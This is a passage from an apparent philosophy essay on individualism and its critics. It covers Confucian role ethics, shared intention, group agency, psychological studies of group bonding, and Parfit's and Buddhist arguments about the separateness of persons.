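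This answer is better than critics of role ethics usually allow, and it resembles Kymlicka's claim that a person can question any one commitment while relying on the others. But Kymlicka was defending a self that can revise its ends, and the more freely the teacher compares and revises her roles, the more she resembles that self. Comparing roles may not help her much in a society where all the available roles teach women to defer. She would then need Xunzi's appeal to what is right, a standard for judging roles that is not itself a role.

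### Roles or virtues?

Other interpreters, including Bryan Van Norden and Philip Ivanhoe, read the early Confucians as virtue ethicists. On this view, the texts describe character traits that a person develops through ritual, study and family life, and good people fill their roles well because they have these traits. Relationships remain essential, since nobody becomes humane without them, but they shape a person's character rather than constitute the person.

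The best evidence for this reading is in Mencius. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not out of a wish to win favour with the parents or a good name among the neighbours. The onlooker need have no relationship to the child. Mencius treats such feelings as the sprouts of virtue, which everyone has and must cultivate. In the *Analects*, Confucius also says that one can take away an army's commander but cannot take away even a common man's will.

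Rosemont and Ames object that "virtue ethics" brings in Aristotle's picture of a rational individual whose character is his private property. They can point out that much of the *Analects* concerns Confucius's conduct towards particular people, and that he rarely defines a trait in general terms. But a virtue reading needs only dispositions that a person takes from one relationship to another, not Aristotle's psychology, and the man at the well already has such a disposition before he meets the child. Qingjuan Sun also points to the Confucian practice of withdrawing from company to examine oneself, which makes most sense if there is a character to examine.

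The virtue reading makes remonstrance easier to understand, since a daughter can draw on her own sense of what is right. It also weakens the Confucian challenge to individualism, because it brings back the self that Rosemont and Ames wanted to do without. Atomism is still false on this reading, and a value individualist still has to explain why so much of a good life consists in serving others well.

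### One body with all things

From the eleventh century, neo-Confucian thinkers based concern for others on more than family ties. Zhang Zai wrote that Heaven is his father and Earth his mother, that all people are his brothers and sisters, and that all things are his companions. Cheng Hao said that a humane (*ren*) person forms one body with everything. Doctors described a numb or paralysed limb as "not *ren*", and he compared a person who feels nothing at another's suffering to someone who has lost the feeling in a hand.

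Wang Yangming (1472–1529) developed the idea from Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well. He argued that we feel alarm because our humanity forms one body with the child. He thought this unity extends beyond our own kind, since we also cannot bear the cries of frightened birds and animals, feel pity when plants are broken, and feel regret even at shattered tiles and stones. In his view, selfish desires make people see themselves as cut off from other things, and moral cultivation removes these desires.

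Wang's onlooker feels his own alarm at the child's danger, not the child's fear, so "one body" here does not mean shared consciousness in the strict sense. The neo-Confucians explained the connection between onlooker and child by claiming that all things share the same vital stuff, *qi*, and the same underlying pattern, *li*. Few philosophers today accept this metaphysics, and Ivanhoe, in *Oneness* (2017), tries to keep the ethical idea by treating oneness as a way of understanding oneself as bound up with other people and nature.

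If I help the child because the child is part of me, I may only be looking after myself, which is Molefe's problem in another form. Cheng Hao's image partly answers this, since someone who pulls her hand out of a fire does not first reason that the hand is hers. But unlike a hand, the child has a point of view, so concern for the child has to include the thought that the fall would be terrible for the child.

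Another worry is that a body may sacrifice its parts. Wang observed that we use our hands and feet to protect our heads, and he used the comparison to explain why we may feed plants to animals and kill animals to feed our parents. He also said that if one meal could save either a parent or a stranger, we would give it to the parent, so he did not think that oneness makes everyone's claims equal. But if we apply the comparison to a town, the town could use the teacher as a body uses a hand, and Nozick's objection would return, since no larger being exists that could benefit from her loss. Wang's oneness gives her a powerful reason to care about her father, her pupils and perhaps even the language, but it does not give other people a reason to treat her life as theirs to use.

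## Shared aims and group agents

In Wang Yangming's example, an onlooker who sees a child about to fall into a well forms one body with the child, but the alarm he feels is his own. People can likewise pursue an aim together, reach decisions as a committee, or feel that they belong to one another without sharing a mind. Critics of individualism sometimes treat such ties as evidence that groups matter in their own right.

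### Painting a house together

Suppose the language teacher and her brother spend a weekend painting their father's house. Two strangers could make the same movements on the same walls without doing anything together. In a similar example from John Searle (1990), people scattered across a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and on another day the same people run to the same spot as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference between such cases must lie mainly in what the people intend.

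Searle thought that each dancer has a "we-intention", which no set of "I intend" thoughts can replace, even if everyone also knows what the others intend. He imagined business graduates who each believe that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own interests, and know that the others believe it too. They have the same goal but do not pursue it together unless they have made a pact. Searle still held that all consciousness is in individual minds. When the brother paints the front door, he thinks of it as his part of what "we" are doing, and he could think this even if his sister had already gone home.

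Ludwig finds it unclear what "we intend" could mean as a description of one person's state of mind. He suggests that the brother has an ordinary intention with an unusual content, "I intend that we paint the house". Michael Bratman also starts from intentions of this form. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022), he lists five conditions that are together enough for a shared intention:

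1. Each sibling intends that they paint the house. To avoid a circle, "they paint" here means only that both of them do some painting, whether or not they do it as a joint project.
2. Each intends that this happen partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing the other to take part.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they work. They can start before choosing a colour, but they cannot paint the same wall white and blue.
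4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, only if the other does.
5. All this is out in the open between them.

Bratman wants to show that someone who can make and keep her own plans needs no radically new mental capacities to share a plan with others. He does not claim that people can act together only in this way.

Margaret Gilbert thinks this leaves out what the siblings owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank when José stops. Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him if he doesn't, but a bystander cannot. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which two people make when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other. They commit to pursuing a goal "as a body", which means acting together much as a single person with that goal would act. Since both made the commitment,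 neither can cancel it alone, and each has the standing to hold the other to it.

The accounts differ most if the brother puts down his brush on Saturday afternoon and goes home. Searle's account concerns what is in each person's head, so it does not settle whether his sister has a complaint. Bratman would call the brother irrational if he still intends that they finish the house, but would say that he has wronged his sister only if some moral principle applies, for example because he promised to help or because she bought the paint after he assured her he would stay. On Gilbert's view, she is entitled to call him back even if nobody promised anything.

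Bratman asks whether such obligations exist when two people walk together briefly, when one has coerced or deceived the other, or when the joint activity is torture. He also imagines admirers of Ayn Rand who play in a string quartet after announcing that they accept no obligations to one another. Their plans and skills seem enough to explain how they play together.

Gilbert has a good reply about the quartet. Her account lets people agree at the outset that anyone may leave, as two acquaintances do when they start talking on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both. She replies to the torture objection that the obligations are not moral. Burglars can rebuke an accomplice for backing out, although all of them ought to back out.

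Her account has more trouble when both parties are insincere. Gilbert says that finishing the house is still the siblings' collective goal even if each secretly plans to ruin the project. It is hard to see how that goal could guide them unless each feels bound by an obligation to the other. Gilbert's response to Bratman, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, considers a different worry, that people bound by joint commitments would live in fear of one another's rebukes. She answers that they need not rebuke one another, and that the commitment would also oblige them to help someone who was falling behind.

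Gomez-Lavin and Rachar point out that Gilbert relies on informal observation, including of herself, and that she and Bratman draw opposite conclusions from very similar examples. Butterfill (2025) argues that philosophers are wrong to look for one correct account, because different accounts fit different cases. That seems right for the siblings, who may have a loose plan one weekend and a firm commitment the next.

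None of these accounts requires a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most writers accept some version of the claim that intentions belong to individuals even when people share them. *Collective consciousness* goes a little further, arguing that people can form a collective subject by taking up the standpoint of "we" and simulating the consciousness of the group. The consciousness is still shared in the loose sense, since each member does the simulating.

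Gilbert comes closest to the relational critics, because the teacher's standing to rebuke her brother comes from something the two of them did together. But strict individualists deny only that relations have *moral* weight of their own, and Gilbert leaves open whether morality requires people to keep their joint commitments. Her account also resembles the consent account of special obligations, since people bind themselves by expressing their readiness to commit jointly. It explains what the brother owes his sister this weekend better than it explains what either of them owes their father.

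### Three judges and a contract

The siblings can settle disagreements by talking, but a court, a company or a political party needs a procedure. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups form judgements of their own and act on them, and are therefore agents. Their best-known argument starts from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose that the teacher leaves in the middle of term and the school sues her. The law makes her liable only if (p) she had a valid contract and (q) she did what such a contract forbids. Three judges disagree:

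| | p: valid contract | q: forbidden conduct | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority judgments, taken together, are not. If the court adopts them, it holds that both conditions for liability are met and that the teacher is not liable.

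List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. If a procedure works for every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike, and treats all propositions alike, it cannot guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent and include everything they imply.

For example, two of the three judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Under a procedure that treats judges alike and propositions alike, the court must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them and has to take a position on every question, it must hold that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true.

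The court therefore has to give something up. It can vote on p and q and derive the verdict from the results, which makes the teacher liable although two of the three judges think she isn't. It can vote only on her liability and find her not liable, but then it cannot give its majority views on p and q as the reason. It can let a presiding judge decide, or accept only what all the judges accept, which here would leave every question open. The judges might also discuss the case until they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. Majority voting is then consistent, because with an odd number of judges the majority always agrees with the one in the middle.

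A group can even choose something that none of its members supports. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each claim. If they vote on the claims and follow the result, the group will choose the sacrifice.

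A group might accept this result because other people rely on the group to be consistent. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending. If its members vote on each question separately, the party may commit itself to an inconsistent budget, and nobody could hold it to its programme.

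*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests whether lawyers treat the US Supreme Court as a single reasoner. In 14 cases, a majority of the justices agreed on a ruling but gave conflicting reasons for it, none of which had majority support. In a 1949 case, for example, the Court held that a resident of Washington, DC, could sue people from Maryland in a federal court, but no majority agreed on why. If later judges thought of the Court as one rational mind, they should have treated the official reasons with as much respect as the ruling that depended on them. They cited the ruling more favourably in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. The sample and the typical difference were both small. List and Pettit could also reply that the Court has not adopted a procedure that would make its reasons consistent. But the result is a useful warning against assuming that an established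 institution has a mind of its own.

Even if a group forms its own judgements, it does not follow that anything can be good or bad for it. The procedure that makes the teacher liable contains nothing that could suffer if she won her appeal. A group agent may be answerable for what it does without having claims of its own. One practical reason to hold it answerable is that people tend to punish individuals less when they do harm together, as participants did in experiments reported in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian 2021), where the same harmful act was punished more when a person committed it alone. Hennig, in *Holistic Arguments for Individualism*, objects that only individual persons can take on moral responsibility, since an agent must be willing to justify herself publicly. A court seems to do something similar when it publishes its reasons, although individual judges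 have to write them.

List and Pettit do not treat group agents as the moral equals of people. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) explains that they think we ought to give such groups legal rights, but more limited ones than individuals have. People can deal with a company only if it can own property and make contracts. This can justify its rights without assuming that the company matters for its own sake, so a normative individualist can accept them.

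### Can a group do well or badly?

People often speak of what is good for a family or a team. Eric Wiland's "What Is Group Well-Being?", in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2022), distinguishes four views of what this could mean:

- Only individuals can do well or badly, and talk of a group's well-being is shorthand. This seems right for people waiting for a shop to open.
- A group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being, such as the sum or the average. Harsanyi's observer ranks societies in this way.
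- It depends partly on the members' well-being and partly on something else, such as the group's success in its mission.
- It depends entirely on something else. A manufacturing firm might do well just by producing a lot, however its workers fare.

Wiland suspects that different views fit different groups. He is most interested in whether a person can be better off simply because her group is. Caring about the group is not enough, because people can also care about whether Pluto is a planet, and nobody thinks their well-being depends on Pluto's.

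Wiland's main example is a cross-country race in which each team has seven runners but only the fastest five count. Arkansas beats Brigham Young University. The two teams' sixth runners finish in the same time, and the one on the losing team grew up in Arkansas and is just as pleased by its victory as the one on the winning team. Their experiences, desires and individual achievements are alike, but Wiland finds it plausible that the runner on the winning team has gained something that the other has not.

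Many people will agree, but the example may not establish what he wants. Wiland himself points out that playing baseball could be good for someone and requires a team, but that this does not make her well-being depend on how well the team is doing. The same could be true of winning. Perhaps it is good for a runner to belong to a winning team, whether or not teams can have well-being.

Wiland's conclusion would not refute value individualism either, since the benefit would still go to a runner. It would refute the narrower view that a person's good depends only on her own experiences, desires and achievements. Value individualism would be threatened if a firm or a language community had a good that was not part of anyone's life and that other people had reason to promote. The fact that a firm can function well or badly does not show that it has such a good, since a car can too, and we do not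 owe it to a car to keep it running.

### Rovane on group persons

The philosopher Carol Rovane makes the strongest argument for giving some groups the standing of persons. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she argues that the Enlightenment idea of the person undermines itself. Her argument depends on the claim that a human being need not have exactly one set of rational capacities. Several humans might form one "group person", and one human might contain several persons, as in the story of Jekyll and Hyde. She allows that perhaps no such case has ever fully occurred, but she thinks that people in joint projects achieve some degree of the unity that makes an individual person.

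Rovane (2014) uses this idea to argue that List and Pettit's position is unstable, because they hold both that groups can be real agents and that human beings are natural persons. On her view, nobody is born with the rational unity that makes an agent. It is "always a product of effort and will", and people can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across a group. If three judges reasoned as one, they would be a single agent, rather than three individual agents and a group agent.

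List and Pettit can naturally reply that a judge can dissent, resign or decide what to have for dinner, and is still a person while doing so. Rovane can answer that those are separate projects, which a separate unity within the same human being carries out. This sounds strange, but someone who thinks personhood consists only in rational unity will find it hard to say why it is wrong.

Rovane's argument that a group reasoning as a unit can be a person is a serious problem for Kantians who base dignity on rational agency alone. They seem forced either to grant that a sufficiently unified company could have the dignity of a person or to find some further reason to exclude it. Individualists who base moral status on the capacity to suffer or enjoy life do not face this choice, because reasoning as a unit does not give a group feelings. They can accept that the company is a person and still deny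 that dissolving it resembles killing someone.

### Do shared feelings make people cooperate?

Groups that lack a procedure may still have a strong sense of belonging. Durkheim thought societies needed common sentiments to hold together, and psychologists have since tested whether feeling united makes people more willing to help one another.

Henri Tajfel and his colleagues studied groups whose members had almost nothing in common. In experiments published in 1971, they told 64 schoolboys from the Bristol area that they were being grouped by their estimates of numbers of dots, and another 48 that they were being grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In fact the researchers assigned the boys at random. Each boy then divided small sums between two others, identified only by number and group, and gained nothing from his own choices. Most favoured their own group.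 In one set of options, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to the other boy, 13 to each, or 7 and 1. Choices tended towards 7 and 1, so boys gave up points for their own side to stay ahead. Fairness also strongly influenced their choices.

The basic finding has held up well. In 2014 Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 results from studies of cooperation in minimal groups and in real ones such as nations. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.32). The preference was stronger when both parties knew which group the other belonged to, which suggests that people partly expect members of their own group to cooperate in return. Tajfel's boys had no time to develop any fellow feeling, so his experiments show how little it takes to divide people, but not what a deep bond adds.

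Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath studied the bonds people form by moving together, as soldiers do when they march. In one of three experiments published in 2009, 30 students walked around a campus in threes, either in step or at their own pace. They then played a game in which everyone earned most if all chose a high number, but anyone who chose high earned less if another player chose low. Those who had walked in step chose higher numbers. In the other two experiments, with 96 and 105 participants, people who had sung or moved in time together also cooperated more, including in a game where each player could earn more by contributing nothing to a common fund.

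Later evidence is mixed. Rennung and Göritz combined 60 experiments in 2016 and found that synchrony had a medium-sized effect on helpful attitudes and behaviour, but its size varied with how well the studies guarded against experimenter influence. In 2022 Atwood, Schachner and Mehr reported that most published studies had not controlled for this adequately and that several replications with better controls had found no effect. They also described synchrony experiments to people who had not taken part in one, and who predicted much the same results as the published studies. Participants may therefore cooperate after moving together partly because they expect to. Marching and singing might still bring people together outside the laboratory, where the same expectations exist, but these experiments do not show that rhythm itself is the cause.

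William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues have studied a much stronger bond, which they call identity fusion. They show people pictures of a small circle representing the self and a large one representing the group, and count people as fused if they choose the picture with the small circle wholly inside the large one. In experiments published in 2010, Spanish students considered versions of the trolley problem. Fused students were much more willing than others to say that they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save five fellow Spaniards. The same was true for saving other Europeans, but not Americans.

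People can easily say in a questionnaire that they would die for strangers. Better evidence comes from a 2014 study by Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others of 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions. Almost all reported fusion with their comrades. Forced to choose the group they were most fused with, 45 per cent of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of those who had given logistical support. The study could not establish whether combat produced the bond or people with stronger bonds went to the front. A 2023 meta-analysis by Varmann and colleagues also found that fused people are more willing to take extreme action for their group, but it relied mostly on correlations and on what people said they would do.

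These experiments support the modest claim that a sense of belonging can make people more willing to cooperate with one another. It can also make them more willing to harm outsiders. In a 2012 experiment by Wiltermuth, people who had moved in time with a partner were more likely to agree when that partner asked them to blast another group with loud noise. Fused Spaniards were also more willing than others to volunteer for a suicidal act that would kill terrorists. But hostility is not inevitable. When Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues had members of minimal groups distribute unpleasant noise instead of money, the usual favouritism largely disappeared, which suggests that it is easier to make people prefer their own group than to make them want to harm another.

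A strong feeling of unity is therefore no evidence that a group's aim is good. Libyan rebels and the men they fought could be equally devoted to their comrades, and the boys from Bristol would have favoured whichever group the experimenters had put them in. If the people in the teacher's town sing the old songs together every week, they may find it easier to raise money for the school, and also easier to shun her for leaving. To defend either, they would have to say what the language is worth and what she owes them, and the warmth they feel when they sing cannot answer those questions.

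## Whether we are separate selves at all

Searle, Bratman and Gilbert start from separate people and ask how they come to act together. Other philosophers argue that the distinction between one person and another is shallow or does not exist. If they are right, the argument from the separateness of persons and the idea that each of us has a special reason to look after ourselves both lose much of their force. Their view seems to help critics of individualism, but if it does away with individuals, it may also do away with friends, daughters and towns.

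### Parfit on dividing in two

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects the common belief that a person is something, such as a soul, over and above a brain, a body and a series of experiences. As a reductionist, he thinks a person's existence consists only in physical and mental events that are connected in certain ways, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on its territory. He calls the most important connection Relation R. The language teacher has this relation to her younger self if she remembers what her younger self did, carries out the plans she made then and keeps the same character, or if a chain of such links joins the two.

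Parfit's main argument uses an imagined operation in which he is one of identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up remember Parfit's life, have his character and believe that they are Parfit. People have survived the loss of half the brain, so he would clearly have survived if just one of the transplants had worked.

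If each half of a man's brain is transplanted into a different body and both transplants work, it is hard to say what has happened to him. He cannot be both people, since they might live at opposite ends of the Earth and fail to recognise each other years later. Nothing could make him one of them rather than the other. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither, but asks "How could a double success be a failure?" and finds it absurd to regard this as death.

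Parfit analyzes personal identity as Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity, plus uniqueness (PI = R + U). Uniqueness means that only one future person has Relation R to me. If two future people had it, neither would be me, but Parfit argues that my relation to one of them could not become much less valuable because the other exists. He concludes that Relation R is what matters in survival, and that identity matters mostly because it usually comes with Relation R. This relation also comes in degrees, so a woman of eighty may be only weakly connected to the girl she was at ten.

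### From a shallow boundary to impartial concern

Parfit found his conclusion liberating. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his view the walls disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people.

Parfit did not think that everyone must react in this way. According to what he calls the Extreme Claim, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures if there is no deep fact of identity. According to the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives us such a reason. He considers both defensible. A comparison with parents supports the Moderate Claim, since they have reason to be specially concerned about their children without being identical to them. Relational critics should like this comparison, because it makes concern for oneself one special tie among others.

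For questions of fairness, he imagines that we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child. It will bring a greater benefit either to the same child as an adult or to his younger brother. Most people think the first case cannot be unfair, because the same person gains. A reductionist will find this less obvious if the child has only weak connections to the adult he will become. He may then draw either of two conclusions:

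- The hardship might be unfair in both cases, so that principles of fair distribution also apply within a single life. Parfit calls this a change in their scope.
- The difference between one life and another might matter less than we thought, so that these principles count for less everywhere. This is a change in their weight.

Parfit thinks reductionism gives some support both to widening the scope of distributive principles and to giving them less weight. If the principles had no weight, the result would be utilitarianism, whatever their scope. Rawls thought that utilitarians treat many people as if they were one. Parfit suggests that they may instead regard each person as less unified than most of us assume. He claims only that reductionism makes the utilitarian view more plausible, and he still finds it implausible to give fairness no weight.

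Thomas Nagel objected that only the scope should change. Suppose that Ben is in pain now so that Ana can enjoy herself. To see a question of fairness here, we need only distinguish two people at the same moment, and a theory about what connects a person to her future does not remove that distinction. Parfit answers that to call people separate is simply to deny that we are all the same person, so if identity is less deep, separateness must be too. That is a good reply about whole lives, but it does little to show that Ana's pleasure makes up for Ben's pain while he is feeling it.

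Other critics doubt that a theory of identity has any consequences for ethics. Susan Wolf argued that no conclusions about what we ought to do follow from reductionism. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit's mistake is to move from his claims about identity to an impersonal form of consequentialism.

Reductionism may also complicate duties owed to particular people. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who asks his wife to promise never to let him act against his ideals, even if he later begs her to let him. In middle age he loses those ideals and tells her he releases her from the promise. She may feel that only the young man she married could release her, and that he no longer exists. The teacher might face the same problem if her father told her to take the job abroad and then, after dementia had changed him, pleaded with her to stay. A reductionist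 can explain why she feels bound by both requests, but not which she should follow.

Parfit's comparison of persons with nations does not support holism. He thinks that if a nation is nothing more than its citizens living together, it is less plausible that we owe duties to the nation itself.

### One body, one agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact unites a person's experiences. She finds the unity in action instead. After surgeons cut the nerves joining the two halves of his brain, one patient tried to embrace his wife with one hand while pushing her away with the other. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about everything, you could do nothing until they settled their differences, because they share one body. Korsgaard adds that when you deliberate, you regard yourself as choosing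 among your desires, rather than waiting to see which desire is strongest.

Similar needs unite a person over time. Careers, friendships and family life take years, and we can pursue them only if we identify with the person who will carry them on. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

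Korsgaard accepts that groups can become agents too, as citizens do when they set up a state with a way of making decisions. This resembles Rovane's view that rational unity takes effort. But Korsgaard thinks the parts of a mind that share a body need unity even more urgently, so that "as things stand" the human body is the basic kind of agent. She allows that technology could change this. Nagel imagined a society that copies each person into new matter every year after age thirty. Korsgaard would count the whole series of copies as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up relationships.

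Her reply explains well why the teacher should plan for her own old age in a way that she need not plan for a stranger's, but less well why others may not make someone suffer for the benefit of strangers. Doing so seems just as wrong when the victim is an infant, who does not plan or deliberate.

*Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) sets out another reply, which the philosopher Tim Christie published in 2009. Christie argues that the separateness of persons may be metaphysically shallow and still matter a great deal, because it has a basis in nature. Each human being has a particular history to draw on, most can plan for their own futures, and each is a separate living organism rather than part of a "super organism" like a hive of bees.

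To show that natural separateness is morally important for creatures like us, Christie imagines beings whose hands fuse with a partner's for several years at a time. One could not keep a promise without the other's cooperation, and imprisoning one for what the other had done would be unjust. A species with a single common mind would need a morality still further from ours. Christie writes about imaginary species, not future technology, but his argument implies that our morality would also have to change if technology joined our bodies or minds.

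Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Parfit could reject this test by arguing that morally important facts do not vary between possible worlds. Natural differences are also not always important, and people have often given far too much weight to those of sex and ancestry. Christie needs to say what is special about the boundary between organisms. The best answer is that an injury to one does not hurt another, which is a fact about who suffers and would hold even if Parfit were right about identity over time. Christie's 2007 thesis, *Persons and partiality*, suggests that separateness helps to explain why we may not assault or kill innocent people whenever that would produce the best result.

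### Pain without an owner

A much older argument denies that anyone is there to suffer. Śāntideva was an Indian Buddhist monk who lived between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* explains the distinction on which the argument depends, between what exists ultimately and what exists only by convention, because people find it useful to group things together. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, discusses the three verses that contain the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

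1. A person is a series of mental states and a collection of parts, and series and collections, such as armies, are not ultimately real.
2. So there is ultimately nobody to whom a pain belongs.
3. If pains have no owners, I cannot single out some of them for prevention because they are mine.
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be prevented.
5. So we should prevent all of it, wherever it occurs.

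Śāntideva may not have written these verses. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the passages on ownerless suffering appear to be later additions by an anonymous editor, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that Śāntideva probably expanded the poem himself. The argument is also odd for a philosopher of his school, which held that nothing, including pain, ultimately exists. Harris, following the philosopher Mark Siderits, thinks the argument uses the premises of other Buddhists, who believed in momentary pains but not in persons, to persuade them.

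Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, raised the best-known objection in *Altruism and Reality* (1998). He argues that selfishness requires only the everyday distinction between oneself and others, which Buddhists accept. Śāntideva must therefore deny that persons exist even by convention. But then there is nobody to relieve anyone's suffering, and the path of the bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings from suffering, makes no sense.

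Barbra Clayton offers a better reading, on which Śāntideva's argument resembles one against discrimination. We can tell people apart, but if all beings want to be free of pain, anyone who favours himself should point to a relevant difference, and a conventional label is not one. Harris replies with a dilemma. If the conventional link between me and my future self is important enough to give me a reason to prevent my own future pain, it also justifies putting that pain first. If the link is too weak to give me that reason, I may stop caring about anyone's future, including my own. Śāntideva offers the same choice between preventing all suffering and preventing none, and he rules out the second option only by saying that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented, which people might stop agreeing on if they stopped believing in selves.

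Other Buddhist ideas may help. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, criticises Williams for assuming that the conventional person must be an individual, and proposes a wider self that includes other people. Harris (2018) thinks that Wolf's objection to Parfit also applies to Śāntideva, but that Buddhists can answer it with their claims about impermanence and suffering. Harris had earlier suggested that the verses may describe a meditation instead of a proof. That seems plausible, since someone who repeatedly thinks of pain as nobody's in particular may well become less selfish, even if the thought does not make selfishness irrational.

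Step 1 also has a consequence for defenders of community, because if a person is no more real than an army, then towns and nations are no more real than persons. Someone who uses the argument to free the teacher from her attachment to herself also removes any ultimate reason for her to put her town first.

### Four ways of being one

Parfit's Extreme Claim and Harris's dilemma raise the same worry. If I learn that my future self is no closer to me than a stranger, I can care more about the stranger or less about myself. In Nautilus' *Is Everyone the Same Person?* (2025), the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch calls caring less about myself the more nihilistic outcome. That outcome would not arise if strangers turned out to be as close to me as I normally think my future self is.

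In *Does Panpsychism Mean That "We Are All One"?*, Mørch looks for a version of this idea that makes sense and would make egoism irrational, like ignoring one's own future pain, and not only immoral. Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is present in all fundamental things, perhaps including electrons, and in some larger things such as human brains. She compares four theses that people have linked to panpsychism, none of which implies that we can feel one another's experiences.

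| Thesis | What it claims | Does it make sense? | Does it make egoism irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same whole | Every mind is a part or aspect of one cosmic mind | Yes | No |
| Same nature | Every experience is a form of one kind of stuff, consciousness | Yes | No |
| Same transcendental self | Everyone has the same true self, which ordinary experience does not reveal | Not fully | Yes |
| Same person | All conscious beings are literally one person | Yes | Yes |

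The idea of a cosmic mind is intelligible, since our minds might belong to it as hue and brightness belong to a colour. But parts of a whole can be completely distinct, and a person who favours one part over the others makes no mistake. Similarly, ordinary holism does not imply that the teacher is irrational to put herself before her town, even if she is part of it.

Mørch compares the consciousness in the same-nature thesis to Aristotle's prime matter, which everything is made of but which never exists without some particular form. The comparison makes sense, but selves that share a nature could still be separate, just as two cups can be made of the same clay.

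The idea of a transcendental self comes from mystical traditions, including the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta, and the philosopher Philip Goff has explored it sympathetically. On this view, meditation can reveal a formless consciousness that is everyone's true self. If so, nobody has reason to favour the everyday self over other people. But it is hard to understand how consciousness can be formless when everyday experience plainly has form. It might be formless only potentially, but then it is unclear why a merely potential self should matter more than the actual one. It might underlie experience as clay underlies a statue, but clay takes on the statue's shape. Mørch concludes that people who have never experienced formless consciousness would have to rely largely on the word of those who have.

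### Zuboff and Kolak on being everyone

Arnold Zuboff and Daniel Kolak defend the claim that we are all the same person. They first ask what makes someone the same person throughout her life. The body replaces most of its cells, and memories and character change. Mørch adapts an example from Roderick Chisholm, in which you are about to take a pill that will erase your memories and reset your personality before you have surgery without anaesthetic. Most people would still fear the pain as their own. So it is hard to find anything that stays the same throughout a life and belongs to only one person. Defenders of individual selves can say there must be a soul or some other hidden ingredient. Zuboff and Kolak instead drop the assumption that a person can be only one being at a time.

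Zuboff proposes that what stays the same is the immediate, first-person character of experience, which Mørch calls subjective presence. Every experience I have is present in this way, and I am gone when no such experience is possible. But other people's experiences are present in exactly the same way. If this presence is what makes an experience mine, every experience is mine, and I am everyone.

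If other people's experiences are also mine, it seems I should feel their toothaches, but I do not. Mørch answers this objection by distinguishing two ways in which an experience can be mine. My present experiences are mine because I have them together, from one point of view. Last night's forgotten dream is also mine, although it left no trace in my memory. According to the thesis, other people's experiences are mine in the same way as the dream.

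The dream took place at another time, while other people's experiences are happening now. Kolak replies that this difference may not matter. One person can see only red at two o'clock and only blue at three. If time can separate one person's experiences, perhaps place can too, so that one person sees only red in one brain and, at the same moment, only blue in another.

This defence makes the view coherent, but the case for its truth is weaker. Every place is "here" to someone standing in it, but that does not make all places the same place. Similarly, every experience could be present to whoever has it without all of them belonging to one person. We can also call the forgotten dream mine simply because it occurred in this brain. Zuboff and Kolak can answer that we seem able to imagine surviving in a new body with no memories, but that may show only that our imagination is a poor guide to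 survival.

Mørch thinks panpsychism makes their argument harder to resist. She restates it in two main premises, that there is no basis for an individual self and that there is a basis for a shared one. Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, can reject the first premise by positing souls. Physicalists have more trouble rejecting it, because there are no sharp physical borders between one possible person and another. But they also have trouble accepting the second premise, because there is no sharp physical border between conscious and unconscious things. Physicalism therefore fits best with the view that there is no self.

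The kind of panpsychism that Mørch considers treats consciousness as the inner nature of everything physical. The border of consciousness is then the sharp one between something and nothing, so consciousness can be the basis of a shared self. Individual selves would correspond to nothing in the physical world. But a panpsychist can consistently believe in them, so panpsychism supports the same-person thesis without implying it. The support also depends on assuming that identity must be all or nothing, which Parfit denied. A panpsychist who agrees with him can accept that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a person has survived, and has much less need of a shared self.

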